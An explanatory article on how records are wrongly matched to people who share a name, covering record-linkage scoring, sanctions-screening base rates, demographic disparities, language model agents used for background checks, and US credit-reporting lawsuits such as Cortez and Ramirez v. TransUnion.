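# Mistaking one person for another with the same name: language model agents, background checks and sanctions screening

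## How a record is matched to a person

Record matching means deciding whether two records describe the same person. Banks, employers, landlords and credit bureaus rely on it when they look someone up, and shared names often cause errors. A namesake is a different person with the same name, or a name similar enough to be mistaken for it. Namesake conflation is the error of attributing one person's facts, records or actions to a namesake.

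Two entries on Pakistan's official list of proscribed persons give the same name, country and sanctions programme, but different national identity numbers and different fathers, so they refer to two people. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, ran the pair through a rule-based matcher from OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists and other public registers into one database. The matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1, even though overlap between identity numbers is one of the 18 features it weighs.

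### Collect, compare, decide, act

Screening systems use quite different software but follow the same four steps: collecting candidate records, comparing identifiers, deciding whether a record belongs to the person, and acting on the decision.

Software first collects the records that agree on a few simple features, such as sex and year of birth, or fragments of the name, because comparing every pair is impractical. A million records make about 500 billion pairs. Binette and Steorts (2020) point out in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* that every record outside the chosen group then counts as a non-match without being compared. Most name searches also use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are as strings so that spelling variants still match. These scores can mislead, as examples from *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian news coverage, show: "Lalu Prasad" and "Lalu Prasad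 Yadav" are one politician, while Bhupinder Singh and Bhupendra Singh are two people.

By design, the candidates left after this step all look alike. Analysts judged that about 81,000 of the roughly 285,000 pairs of person records in the OpenSanctions data referred to different people.

Records are compared using identifiers, which are facts that help to tell people apart, such as date of birth, address, middle name or identity number. Some identifiers are stronger evidence than others, so the standard statistical method gives each a weight, log₂(m/u). Here m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to one person, and u is the probability that it agrees when they belong to two. Suppose the date of birth agrees in 95% of true pairs, and two strangers share a full date of birth about once in 18,000. Agreement then adds about 14 points to the pair's score, and disagreement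 subtracts about 4. Agreement on sex adds only 1 point, since half of all strangers agree on it too. A blank field usually leaves the score unchanged. Name-only matching compares first and last names and no other identifier.

In the 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, which still underlies much of the field, a comparison could be judged a match, a non-match or undecided. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) explains that their rule limits the rates of false matches and false non-matches, then leaves as few cases undecided as possible. People review the undecided cases by hand.

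Sometimes the evidence is too thin to decide whether two records match. Binette and Steorts reproduce two entries from the public voter roll of Durham County, North Carolina, with the same name, middle initial, age and sex but different registration numbers. They could be two women, or one woman who moved house, since the roll often lists the same voter twice for that reason. Declaring a match on such evidence is an unsupported match, even if the guess turns out to be right. The alternative is to escalate, which means passing the case to a person or a further check. Escalating when the evidence was enough to decide is over-escalation, and it wastes the reviewer's time.

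Once someone decides whether a record matches a person, acting on that decision can be quick and hard to undo. A sanctions list is an official list of people and organisations with whom the law restricts dealings. OFAC, the US Treasury office that keeps the main American lists, rewrote its advice on possible matches in September 2026. When a screening system raises an alert, a possible match for someone to confirm or clear, OFAC wants the bank to compare every detail of the list entry with what it knows about the customer. If it doesn't know enough, the bank may have to ask for a birth certificate or a driving licence. A bank that can reasonably rule the match out may go ahead with the transaction. Otherwise it may have to freeze the money, and if it does, it must report this to OFAC within ten business days. The bank has to make the decision because OFAC does not confirm or reject matches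 itself.

### False matches and missed matches

*Data linkage in medical research* (Harron, 2022) distinguishes false matches, which link records of different people, from missed matches, which fail to link records of the same person. A missed match means the search fails to find a true record. If the evidence stays the same, the only thing left to adjust is the score at which a pair counts as a match, and raising it reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

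Nitsch, Morton and colleagues (2006) measured the trade-off in *How good is probabilistic record linkage to reconstruct reproductive histories?* They linked women born in Aberdeen in the 1950s to Scottish maternity records by surname, maiden name, initials, date of birth and postcode, then checked the links against what 2,604 of the women had reported about their own children.

| Cut-off score | Births linked to a woman in error | Births missed | Share of reported Scottish births found |
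|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 134 | 454 | 92% |
| 24 | 68 | 775 | 86% |
| 31 | 28 | 1,777 | 68% |
| 40 | 3 | 4,383 | 21% |

Almost all of the 454 births missed at the lowest cut-off occurred before 1976, when the maternity register did not yet cover the whole country, so the cut-off did not cause those misses. Raising the cut-off caused the increase from 454 to 4,383 missed births.

The trade-off between missed and false links can be much worse than this. *Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases* describes an attempt in Brazil to link stillbirths to notifications of dengue in pregnancy, with 191 true pairs to find. A strict cut-off produced 102 true links and 23 false ones. A looser one added 12 true links and 651 false ones.

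Better evidence can reduce false matches and missed matches at the same time. Nitsch and colleagues suggest that with more matching fields they could have used a higher cut-off without losing so many births. One field is enough to tell the two men in Pakistan apart, because their identity numbers differ.

The right cut-off depends on what a match is used for. Harron contrasts a system that guides drug treatment, where a false match could give a treatment to the wrong patient, with invitations to a health screening programme, where a few misdirected letters do little harm. OpenSanctions set its matcher's cut-off very low, at 0.15, to catch nearly every possible match, and left analysts to throw out the false ones. The 0.98 score did no damage there because an analyst looked at the two entries and kept them apart, but it would do damage in a system that acted on the score alone. OFAC's search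 tool has a slider that lets users set how close a name must be, and OFAC recommends no setting.

### Who does the matching, and who bears the mistakes

In the United States, consumer reporting agencies, which assemble reports about people for others to use, do much of this work. The best known are the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Others screen job applicants and tenants. CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, notes that most landlords and employers use background reports, and that errors in them can make people lose out on a job, a home or a loan, or get worse terms. The CFPB (2025) has since withdrawn the opinion along with many other guidance documents, but its description of the industry did not depend on its legal force. Banks do their own matching, or buy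 software for it, when they check customers against sanctions lists. They may close an account or freeze a payment because the customer shares a name with someone on a list.

A bank that misses a sanctioned person risks a fine, and Smith and colleagues mention fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the bank stops a namesake by mistake, the namesake bears most of the harm. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore has a reason to set it low, and the namesake has no say in it. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA), which governs reports that lenders, employers and landlords use, creates an opposing incentive by requiring reasonable procedures for accuracy.

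Sanctions screening is also difficult because there may be little besides the name to compare. OpenSanctions writes in *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) that "a name might be all you've got."

### When a language model agent does it

A language model agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as web search, email or databases. Language models can be very good at comparing two structured records, as Smith and colleagues found, but an agent mostly works from free text on the open web. A news report of an arrest may give a name, an age and a town, while the customer's file may hold a name, a date of birth and an address in another town. Often the name is the only detail that both contain.

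Adverse media screening, a search of the news for crime or misconduct linked to a customer or applicant, shows the difficulty. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) describe an agent they built for it in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*. The agent can start from only a name. It takes the top ten search results, splits the pages into passages and asks a language model three questions about each page: how confident it is that the page "describes a person named [name]", how negative the description is, and how risky the activity is. A final call to the model combines the answers into one risk score with a written justification.

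The identity question is the system's main weakness. A model could confidently and correctly answer that a report describes a person of the given name, even when the report is about a namesake. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the system may conflate people who share a name, and that a date of birth or a known employer would help. An operator can supply such details, but the default question does not ask about them.

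Instructions that suit structured records can also go wrong here. Smith and colleagues told their models to look for contradictions, to treat missing fields as normal, and to answer "same person" unless something conflicted. That makes sense for their data, where about three quarters of the pairs are true matches and many records include dates or numbers that could conflict. But two web pages without dates of birth contain very little that could conflict, so a model following the same rule would judge most pairs of namesakes to be the same person.

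An agent may also pick its own identifiers, such as a job title, a city or a line in a search result, whereas a conventional matcher uses a fixed list of fields that someone can inspect. *SearchAuditor* (2026), an audit of search agents, includes a run in which the model Kimi K2.6 had to find a person from a few biographical clues. The audit faults the model for letting a search snippet define who the person was, and the snippet's description then appeared in the agent's next search. Once that happens, each new result is likely to fit the person the agent has already chosen.

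Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own agent in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*. The agent compiles dossiers on medical researchers, deciding for itself what to search for and when to stop. An error in the profile, they write, "cascades to every publication, grant, impact, and summary." Two members of staff checked 507 findings on ten researchers, and at least one of them rejected 93. None of those 93 had a wrong person recorded as the main cause. This is reassuring, but the agent began with each researcher's institution and any grant records on file, and people with university web pages and grant numbers are far easier to identify than most job applicants.

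The largest change is probably that one agent can now search, judge, write and act in a single run. Previously, a matcher raised an alert, and an analyst saw the two entries side by side before anyone acted. When an agent mistakes a namesake for the applicant, its reader gets a finished paragraph that puts the namesake's conviction next to the applicant's real career, with a link for each. If the agent has an email account, it may already have sent that paragraph to someone. Cost is no longer much of a barrier. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built to measure the privacy risk, that could assemble a profile from a name and an affiliation in under ten minutes for under $3.

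These mix-ups can be avoided. The tool in *mimeo* (2026), which compiles the public work of well-known experts, runs one search before collecting anything to check whether several notable people share the name, such as an economist and a basketball coach. If they do, the user chooses the right person, or the run stops if it is unattended.

### Conflation, invention and mix-ups inside a story

When a system writes something false about a person, it may have confused them with someone of the same name, but there are other possible explanations. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a harmless case of this confusion. A language model pipeline merged Eleonora Gonzaga (1493–1550), the mother of a duke of Urbino, with a woman of the same name who lived a century later, so facts that were true of one woman were attached to the other.

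Invention differs from conflation in that the model produces a false fact with no source. Chernakov and colleagues list it as a separate limitation, and their remedy is to make the model answer from the pages it has retrieved. That doesn't prevent conflation, because the page about the namesake exists, the link works, and the page supports the sentence word for word. A reviewer who checks only whether the source backs the claim will approve the sentence. Arvan and colleagues were right to give their reviewers separate labels for "wrong person" and "unsupported by source", because the two errors call for different checks.

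In a shared-story mix-up, the page mentions the right person, but the system gives that person someone else's role in the story. It may describe a reporter who covered a trial as the defendant, or a witness as the victim. The names need not be similar, and comparing dates of birth would not catch the error, because the system has identified the right person and is wrong only about their role.

*Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) describes a related case with two made-up companies, Acme Cloud and Acme AI. An agent reads about a partnership and takes it as proof that the two are one firm. Further searches find three more items that seem to agree, but all three trace back to the same promotional announcement. The paper's proposed guardrail leaves undecided whether to treat the companies as one, because no independent evidence shows that they are the same. The example falls between conflation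 and a shared-story mix-up because the companies' names are alike as well as their stories, and real cases will often be as hard to classify.

When a chatbot answers from memory and cites nothing, it can be impossible to tell from the outside whether a false accusation came from a namesake, came from a garbled news story or was made up. A search for the name sometimes turns up another person whose record fits, which makes conflation the likelier explanation. Finding no such person is much weaker evidence against conflation, since many people with records have left little trace online.

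## How much a shared name proves

A shared name is strong evidence when few people have it and weak evidence when thousands do. The 2010 US census counted 2,442,977 people with the surname Smith, about 1 in 126, according to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census*. Smith was still the most common surname in the 2020 census, and the top five were the same as in 2000, according to the Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026).

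The Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) explains that its files list first names and last names separately, so any figure for a full name is an estimate. The CFPB cited a study by Lee Hartman of Southern Illinois University, which estimated that over 30,000 Americans are named James Smith.

### How many David Smiths are there?

The CFPB also repeated a much larger figure from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which wrote in *Smith v. LexisNexis* (2016) that over 125,000 people named David Smith live in the United States.

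A rough check is to multiply the number of Smiths by the share of Americans named David. David ranks just below James and just above Robert in the 2020 census. Sherwood News' *The most popular male and female names in the US* gives 3 million for James, and Braverman (2026), in *Michael, John, James, David*, gives 2.8 million for Robert. The number of Davids is therefore between the two, or about 0.9% of a population of 331 million. If the same share of the 2.44 million Smiths are named David, there are about 21,000 or 22,000 David Smiths, roughly a sixth of the court's figure.

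The check assumes that Smiths name their sons the way everyone else does, which is probably wrong, since people with English surnames tend to have traditional English first names. The same calculation gives only 22,000 people named James Smith, well short of Hartman's 30,000. FiveThirtyEight's *Most Common Name* dealt with this by multiplying the separate odds and then adjusting the results with Hartman's figures. The highest of the other estimates, 41,353 people named David Smith, comes from *Top20 Full Names* on the commercial site MyNameStats.com and is only a third of the court's 125,000. For the court's number to be right, about one in twenty Smiths of both sexes would have to be named David.

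So the court's figure is almost certainly wrong, but its argument still holds, because far fewer David Smiths are enough to make a match on name and date of birth unsafe.

### Adding identifiers one at a time

Suppose 30,000 adults share a name, and their dates of birth are spread randomly and evenly over 60 years, or about 22,000 dates. Each would have an average of about 1.4 namesakes born on the same date (29,999 ÷ 22,000), and about three quarters would have at least one. For 41,000 David Smiths the average would be 1.9, and for 21,000 it would be about 1.

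According to Midpage's summary of *David Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solutions*, LexisNexis's search matched first name, last name and birth date and returned the criminal record of a David Smith with a different middle name.

The table shows how many namesakes remain for each of the 30,000 people as more identifiers match. It uses round guesses that 1 namesake in 30 has the same middle name and 1 in 300 lives in the same county, which would have about a million people.

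| What agrees, besides the name | Namesakes left, year of birth only | Namesakes left, full date of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 500 | 1.4 |
| Birth and middle name | 17 | 0.05 |
| Birth, middle name and county | 0.06 | 0.00015 |
| All of these and an identity number | None, barring errors | None, barring errors |

A year of birth is much weaker evidence than a full date of birth, and a news report that gives someone's age is no better. Even with the middle name added, 17 people still fit. An identity number settles the question when both records have one, but the criminal records in the LexisNexis case had no Social Security numbers.

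Multiplying the shares like this assumes that the identifiers are independent of each other and of the name, and they aren't.

First names go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be of similar age. The Washington Times (2026) lists the top names for boys born in 2020 as Liam, Noah, Oliver, Elijah and William. The top five for the whole population are Michael, John, James, David and Robert. If half of the 30,000 were born within the same 15 years, each person in that half would have 2.7 namesakes with the same date of birth, and the average for the whole group would rise from 1.4 to 1.8.

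Names also cluster by region. If a name is five times as common in one county as in the country, a match on that county is worth a fifth of what the table assumes. A county match also proves almost nothing when an employer searches only the local county's court records, because the county will match for nearly every candidate.

The worst case is within families, where a father and son with the same name may also share a middle name, an address and a county. If the record gave only a year of birth and someone had copied it wrongly, the table would make a match between them look close to certain. Only the full date of birth or an identity number distinguishes them.

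### Turning the evidence into a score

Fellegi and Sunter's method puts the same arithmetic into a form that software can use. Agreement on a field adds log₂(m/u) points to a pair's score, where m is the chance that the field agrees if both records describe the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees if they describe different people. Disagreement adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is negative. Each point doubles the odds that the two records describe the same person, so the points can be added up, provided the fields are independent.

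A surname's weight depends on which surname it is. Smith has a u of about 1 in 126. A surname with 100 bearers has a u of about 1 in 3.1 million, and most surnames are at least that rare. Respondents to the 2010 census reported about 6.3 million surnames, according to the Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), and only 162,253 of them had 100 bearers or more. (Some of the rest are probably misspellings.)

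The table takes m as 95% for everything except the county. People move, so there it is 80%.

| Field | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname Smith | 1 in 126 | +6.9 | −4.3 |
| Surname with 100 bearers | 1 in 3.1 million | +21.5 | −4.3 |
| First name James | 1 in 110 | +6.7 | −4.3 |
| Full date of birth | 1 in 22,000 | +14.4 | −4.3 |
| Middle name | 1 in 30 | +4.8 | −4.3 |
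| County | 1 in 300 | +7.9 | −2.3 |

A match on the rare surname adds 14.6 points more than a match on Smith, and that difference is about what a match on a full date of birth adds. A fuzzy name score doesn't reflect this difference, because it rates "Smith" against "Smith" and a rare surname against itself as equally perfect matches. Fuzzy matching also lowers the weight of a rare name. If the software accepts ten similar surnames with 100 bearers each as agreeing, u (the probability that two different people's surnames agree) is ten times as high and the weight drops by 3.3 points.

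The method then needs two thresholds. Fellegi and Sunter rank every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement from highest score to lowest. Starting at the top, they call patterns matches until they reach the rate of false matches that the user will accept. Starting at the bottom, they call patterns non-matches until they reach the acceptable rate of missed matches. They leave the patterns in between undecided.

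Suppose a criminal record belongs to one of about 260 million American adults, and an employer wants to know if it belongs to a particular applicant. Before any comparison, the odds of a match are 1 to 260 million, which is 28 points below even. The record and the applicant therefore need 28 points to reach a 50% chance of a match and about 35 to reach 99%. Below about 21 points, the chance is under 1%.

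Two records for James Smith with the same date of birth score 28 points, which means an even chance that they belong to the same person. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a common name and date of birth fit the right person and about one other. If the middle names also match, the chance rises to about 97%, but the score of 32.8 is still in the undecided band. A matching county as well raises the score to 40.7, which is a clear match if the fields are independent.

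If the middle names disagree, the score falls to 23.7, or about a 5% chance that the records describe the same person. The match is still undecided, because a 95% value for m means that one true pair in twenty has a wrong middle name in one of its records. If only 1% of true pairs disagreed, the score would be 21.4 and the chance about 1%. How much a disagreement counts against a match therefore depends on how often the records contain mistakes, which someone has to measure.

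For the surname with 100 bearers, agreement on the surname and the first name James scores 28.2, which is again about an even chance without a date of birth. A matching date of birth raises the odds to roughly 25,000 to 1, but the true odds are lower because bearers of a rare surname are often relatives, who may live near each other and reuse first names. Adding a point for agreement on sex would again be a mistake, since the name James already makes it almost certain that the person is a man.

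### Why almost every sanctions alert is false

The starting odds matter even more in sanctions screening, because very few customers are on a list. Suppose a bank has a million customers, ten of whom are on a sanctions list. The base rate, the share of screened people who truly are the person on the list, is 1 in 100,000. If the screening system raises an alert for all ten and for 1% of everyone else, mostly because of similar names, it produces about 10,000 false alerts, and only about 1 alert in 1,000 is correct. These numbers are invented, and measured alert rates differ from bank to bank, but the same pattern holds for any rare target.

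Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is true:

P(listed | alert) = (1 × 0.00001) ÷ (1 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

The bank gets 10 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so 99.9% of its alerts are false. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of customers, about 99% of its alerts would still be false. For half of the alerts to be true, the system could wrongly flag only about 1 customer in 100,000.

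An analyst or language model agent that cleared all 10,010 alerts without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time and would miss every sanctioned customer. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging how well either does the job.

The reliability of a name match depends mostly on the next identifier. If the list and the bank both have a full date of birth, the dates agree for about 9.5 of the 10 true alerts and, by chance, for about 0.5 of the false ones, so a match on both name and date of birth is right about 95% of the time. With only a year of birth, about 167 false alerts would also agree, and the match would be right about 5% of the time. If the list has only a name, the chance that an alert is right remains 1 in 1,000.

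A higher base rate makes a much larger share of alerts true but only slightly reduces the number of people wrongly matched. Suppose the same system screened a million people, 100,000 of whom had a record. It would raise 100,000 true alerts and 9,000 false ones, so about 92% of alerts would be true. But 9,000 people would still be matched to someone else's record, compared with 10,000 before.

### Why one rule makes more mistakes for some groups

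Surnames are much less varied in some groups than in others. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of Hispanic Americans, while 319 were needed to cover the same share of non-Hispanic white Americans. The CFPB also noted that 16.3% of Hispanic respondents had one of their group's ten most common surnames, against 4.5% of non-Hispanic white respondents.

The 2020 figures are a little closer together. The Washington Times reports how many surnames cover a quarter of each group, which gives a minimum for the chance that two random members share a surname. If 35 surnames cover a quarter of a group in equal parts, the chance that two random members share one of them is 0.25² ÷ 35, or about 1 in 560. Unequal shares and the remaining surnames make the true chance higher.

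| Group, 2020 census | Surnames that cover a quarter of the group | Chance that two members share one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 35 | at least 1 in 560 |
| Asian | 45 | at least 1 in 720 |
| Black | 50 | at least 1 in 800 |
| American Indian | 160 | at least 1 in 2,560 |
| White | 334 | at least 1 in 5,340 |

By this measure, two Hispanic strangers are over nine times as likely as two white strangers to share a surname. The real ratio may be smaller, since including the omitted surnames would probably raise the figure for white people by a larger proportion. Full names show the same pattern. Four of the thirteen most common in Hartman's study are Maria Garcia, Maria Rodriguez, Maria Hernandez and Maria Martinez, each with more than 25,000 bearers.

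Hispanic, Asian and Black people more often share a name with someone else by chance. Matching records by name alone is therefore more likely to link them to another person's conviction or eviction, even when the same rule applies to everyone.

Weighting a match by how common the name is helps, but weights based on national counts can still be wrong. About 1 in 265 Americans has the surname Garcia, but about 91% of Garcias identify as Hispanic, and among Hispanic Americans the figure is roughly 1 in 50. If the record and the applicant both come from a mostly Hispanic area, the national figure makes the match look about 2.5 points stronger than it is, which is more than a fivefold error in the odds. Correct weights also have a drawback. A match to a Maria Garcia then needs more evidence to clear the upper threshold, so more of the records about her will go to a person for review. She may wait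 longer for a job or a flat, although that is still better than having a stranger's conviction on her report.

Old name tables cause a smaller error. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the Census 2000* lists 858,289 people named Garcia. By 2010 there were 1,166,120, while the number of Smiths had risen by less than 3%. The number of Zhangs grew by 74% between 2010 and 2020, to about 122,000. A matcher that still used the 2010 table would give Zhang less than one point too much weight.

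Men are more likely than women to be mistaken for someone with the same name. The Census Bureau found that 16% of men have one of the ten most common male first names, while a little under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female first names.

### A check on real voter rolls

*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) examines how many people voted twice in the 2012 US presidential election. A 2017 draft of the study reports more than two million pairs of voting records nationwide with the same first name, last name and date of birth.

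Many of these had to be coincidences, because if 15,000 voters share one name, chance alone produces about 5,000 pairs with the same date of birth. The researchers therefore used a statistical model of birth dates to estimate how many people had voted twice, and arrived at about 1 voter in 4,000. With somewhat over 100 million voters, that is around 30,000 people, so about 98% of the two million cases were not double votes. The true number may be lower still, because an audit found small errors in the electronic records of who had voted.

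Goel and colleagues also tested a proposal to find pairs of registrations with the same name and birth date and delete the older one. For a group of states that share Social Security numbers, which make it easier to tell who may have voted twice, they estimated that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. The Stanford Policy Lab's *One Person, One Vote*, a summary by the same team, similarly reports that the Interstate Crosscheck Program, a scheme for catching double voters, can burden hundreds of legitimate voters for every double vote prevented.

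The 300 includes more than namesakes. Someone who moved, registered again and then voted once on the old registration would also lose a legitimate vote, even though both registrations were theirs. The two million cases are clearer evidence on shared names, and less than 2% of the matches on name and date of birth in those cases pointed to a double voter.

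## Lawsuits and enforcement over background checks, tenant screening and credit reports

Mistaken identity is one of the problems Congress wrote the FCRA to solve. When Senator William Proxmire introduced an early version in 1968, he described a case in which "two individuals with the same names are confused" and one loses credit because of something the other did. The lawsuits and enforcement actions since then are a good record of the matching rules companies used, because plaintiffs and regulators could demand details that the companies had no reason to publish.

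### What the law asks of a reporting agency

Section 607(b) of the FCRA requires consumer reporting agencies to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person a report concerns. A wrong report does not by itself prove a breach, because the plaintiff must also show that the agency's procedures were unreasonable. The CFPB interpreted the section as covering identity as well as content, so a correct conviction record is inaccurate if it appears on a namesake's report.

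Other sections give people a chance to catch the mistake. An employer needs an applicant's written permission before it buys a report on them, and must send them a copy before turning them down because of it. A landlord doesn't have to send a copy first, but both must tell a rejected applicant which agency supplied the report. The applicant can then dispute an entry, and the agency must correct or delete whatever it can't verify. The agency normally has 30 days to check, and by then most flats will have gone to someone else.

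An agency that breaches the law through negligence pays for the harm it caused, plus legal fees. If the breach was wilful, each victim can get between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a jury can add punitive damages. These sums add up fast in a class action against a company with a very large database, according to an article in the National Law Review.

The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a violation can be wilful if it is reckless, even if it is not deliberate. An agency can therefore break the law wilfully by running an unjustifiably high risk of breaking it. In *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2017), a judge in the Northern District of California wrote that a plaintiff can prove a wilful violation without showing that the defendant broke clearly established law, so the plaintiff does not need an earlier court decision on the same point.

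### Two sanctions cases and one matching rule

When Sandra Cortez was buying a car, the dealer's credit report on her included a sanctions alert. TransUnion had checked only her name against OFAC's list, although its own file gave her middle name as Jean and her birth year as 1944. The woman on the list was Sandra Quintero Cortes, spelled with an "s" and born in 1971, according to ASIS's *Credit Reporting Agencies Responsible for Watch List Errors* (2010).

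TransUnion argued that it had only passed on OFAC's information and was not responsible for its accuracy, but OFAC's entry was accurate. TransUnion made the error when it attached the entry to Cortez. The company also argued that an alert was part of neither her "consumer report" nor her "file", as the FCRA uses those words. If this argument had succeeded, agencies would have owed no duty of accuracy on alerts and people would have had no right to see them.

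The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all of this. Chief Judge McKee (2010), in *Sandra Cortez v. Trans Union*, upheld the jury's award of $50,000 in compensation and the trial judge's cut in punitive damages from $750,000 to $100,000. The dealer eventually worked out that Cortez was not on the list, and *A Record FCRA Verdict Entered Against TransUnion*, a law firm's client alert, describes her as having suffered no negative effects. The jury evidently disagreed, since it compensated her for harm.

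The judges also noted that the report called Cortez a match rather than a possible match. By the next case, TransUnion had changed the wording to "potential match", but it was still found liable.

In early 2011, months after the Cortez ruling, a car dealer saw a sanctions alert on Sergio Ramirez's credit report and refused to sell to him. TransUnion was still matching on first and last names only (Midpage, 2021). When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company left out the alert and sent a separate letter about it, without the summary of rights that the FCRA requires.

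Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. In 2017 a jury awarded each of them $984 in statutory damages and $6,353 in punitive damages, a total of more than $60 million. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed in 2020 that the breach was wilful, because the Cortez ruling should have made the law clear to TransUnion. But it found the punitive damages too high and cut them to four times the statutory damages, reducing the total to about $40 million.

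The Supreme Court then threw out most of the award on a different question, who had the right to sue in federal court. Under the US Constitution, federal courts can award damages only to someone who has suffered a concrete injury, and a company's violation of a statute isn't enough by itself. To decide whether an injury is concrete, the Court asks whether it closely resembles a harm that courts have traditionally recognised. Here the Court compared it to defamation, which requires the defendant to have communicated the damaging statement to someone else.

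The two sides had agreed that TransUnion sent potential creditors reports with alerts on 1,853 class members, including Ramirez, during the seven months that the case covered. Those 1,853 could sue over the matching. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was literally true and so could not defame anyone, but the Court thought that falsely suggesting that someone might be a terrorist or drug trafficker was harmful enough. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, which the majority compared to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. A serious and imminent risk that an alert would be sent later could support a request for an order to fix the file, but not a claim for damages. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing letters, because nobody had shown that they harmed anyone else.

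Four of the nine justices dissented. Justice Thomas noted that TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the alerts in seven months, and asked what risk would be enough if that wasn't. That seems a fair question, since anyone with an alert on file could have joined the 1,853 by applying for credit once. The case went back to the lower courts, and TransUnion settled it in 2022 for about $9 million, less than a sixth of the jury's award.

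Under the ruling, a person can be wrongly matched and still be unable to sue in federal court. The same rule produced all 8,185 alerts, and the Court did not find that the 6,332 alerts were any more accurate than the rest. Some of the people excluded from federal court can still try a state court. The law firm Littler reports that more FCRA claims have started or stayed in state courts since 2016, when an earlier Supreme Court decision tightened the injury requirement. California's appeal courts have split over whether a plaintiff needs a concrete injury in state court too.

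It is unclear whether the litigation ended the practice. In August 2020, six months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the lawyers who had represented Cortez and Ramirez sued TransUnion again. The new suit, *Al Shaikli v. Trans Union LLC*, alleged that the company still matched on first and last names and ignored dates of birth even where it had them, according to the National Law Review. The complaint quotes the Cortez ruling that maximum possible accuracy takes "more than merely allowing for the possibility of accuracy".

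### Criminal records and tenants

The matching rule in criminal record checks was usually a little better than name-only matching, and courts and regulators had to decide how much better it needed to be.

David Alan Smith, a delivery driver, had to apply for his own job after Great Lakes Wine and Spirits bought his employer. Great Lakes ordered a background check from LexisNexis and supplied his name, date of birth and Social Security number, but no middle name. The check returned the Florida fraud convictions of David Oscar Smith, and Great Lakes withdrew its job offer. According to Midpage's *Smith v. Lexisnexis Screening Solutions, Inc* (2014), LexisNexis issued a clean report after Smith disputed the first one, and he started work about six weeks late.

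LexisNexis's form asked for a middle name but let the customer leave it blank. Requiring one would have been the easiest safeguard available, because a middle name rules out nearly all namesakes who share a date of birth. Justia's *Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Sols., Inc* (2016), a summary of the appeal, adds that LexisNexis did not check the criminal record against a credit report that showed the plaintiff's middle initial.

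The jury gave Smith $75,000 for lost wages, distress and damage to his reputation. The Sixth Circuit upheld that award but overturned the punitive damages, which the trial judge had already reduced to $150,000. It held that a reasonable jury could find LexisNexis negligent, but that there was too little evidence that the company had been wilful. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Reverses Punitive Award in FCRA Case* notes that the judges called even the negligence finding a "close call". TransUnion's position in the Ramirez case was much worse, because a court had already told TransUnion that its rule was unlawful.

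Federal regulators have brought several similar cases. The CFPB enforces the FCRA against these companies, as does the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection more generally.

| Company and year | Records | What the regulator objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoTrack, 2014 | Sex offender registry, for employers | Matched on name only | $1 million penalty, all but $60,000 suspended |
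| General Information Services, 2015 | Criminal, for employers | Let employers leave out the middle name | $10.5 million for consumers, $2.5 million penalty |
| RealPage, 2018 | Criminal, for landlords | Required an exact match on last name only, with loose matches on first name, middle name and date of birth | $3 million penalty |
| Sterling, 2019 | Criminal, for employers | Could accept first and last name plus either date of birth or address | $6 million for consumers, $2.5 million penalty |
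| AppFolio, 2020 | Criminal and eviction, for landlords | Passed on a vendor's records without adequate checks on their accuracy | $4.25 million penalty |
| TransUnion's rental screening business, 2023 | Eviction, for landlords | Reported sealed cases, repeated entries for one case and wrong or missing outcomes | $11 million for consumers, $4 million penalty |

All six companies settled or agreed to an order, so no judge decided whether these rules broke the law. The table is best read as a list of what regulators were willing to challenge.

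The Sterling case is the most instructive because matching on name and date of birth sounds careful. The CFPB alleged that people with common names might also share a date of birth or address, which raised the risk of false matches. The arithmetic supports this concern about dates of birth for names like John Smith, but not for rare names. Matching on name and address is no safer, because a father and son may share both. A rule that accepts either identifier is only as reliable as the weaker one in each case.

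RealPage's rule was weaker still, though how much weaker depends on how loose a match it accepted. If the software had accepted any date in the right year, the chance of a coincidental match on birth date would have risen from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 60. Requiring an exact last name also gives the least protection to people with the most common surnames, and Hispanic, Asian and Black Americans are the most likely to share surnames.

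The 2023 case concerns reports that matched the right person but gave a false picture of them. A landlord might see the same eviction three times, or see a case the tenant won with no mention of the outcome. Better matching would not have fixed these errors. AppFolio's case involves mismatches as well as these errors, because a company that buys records from someone else inherits both.

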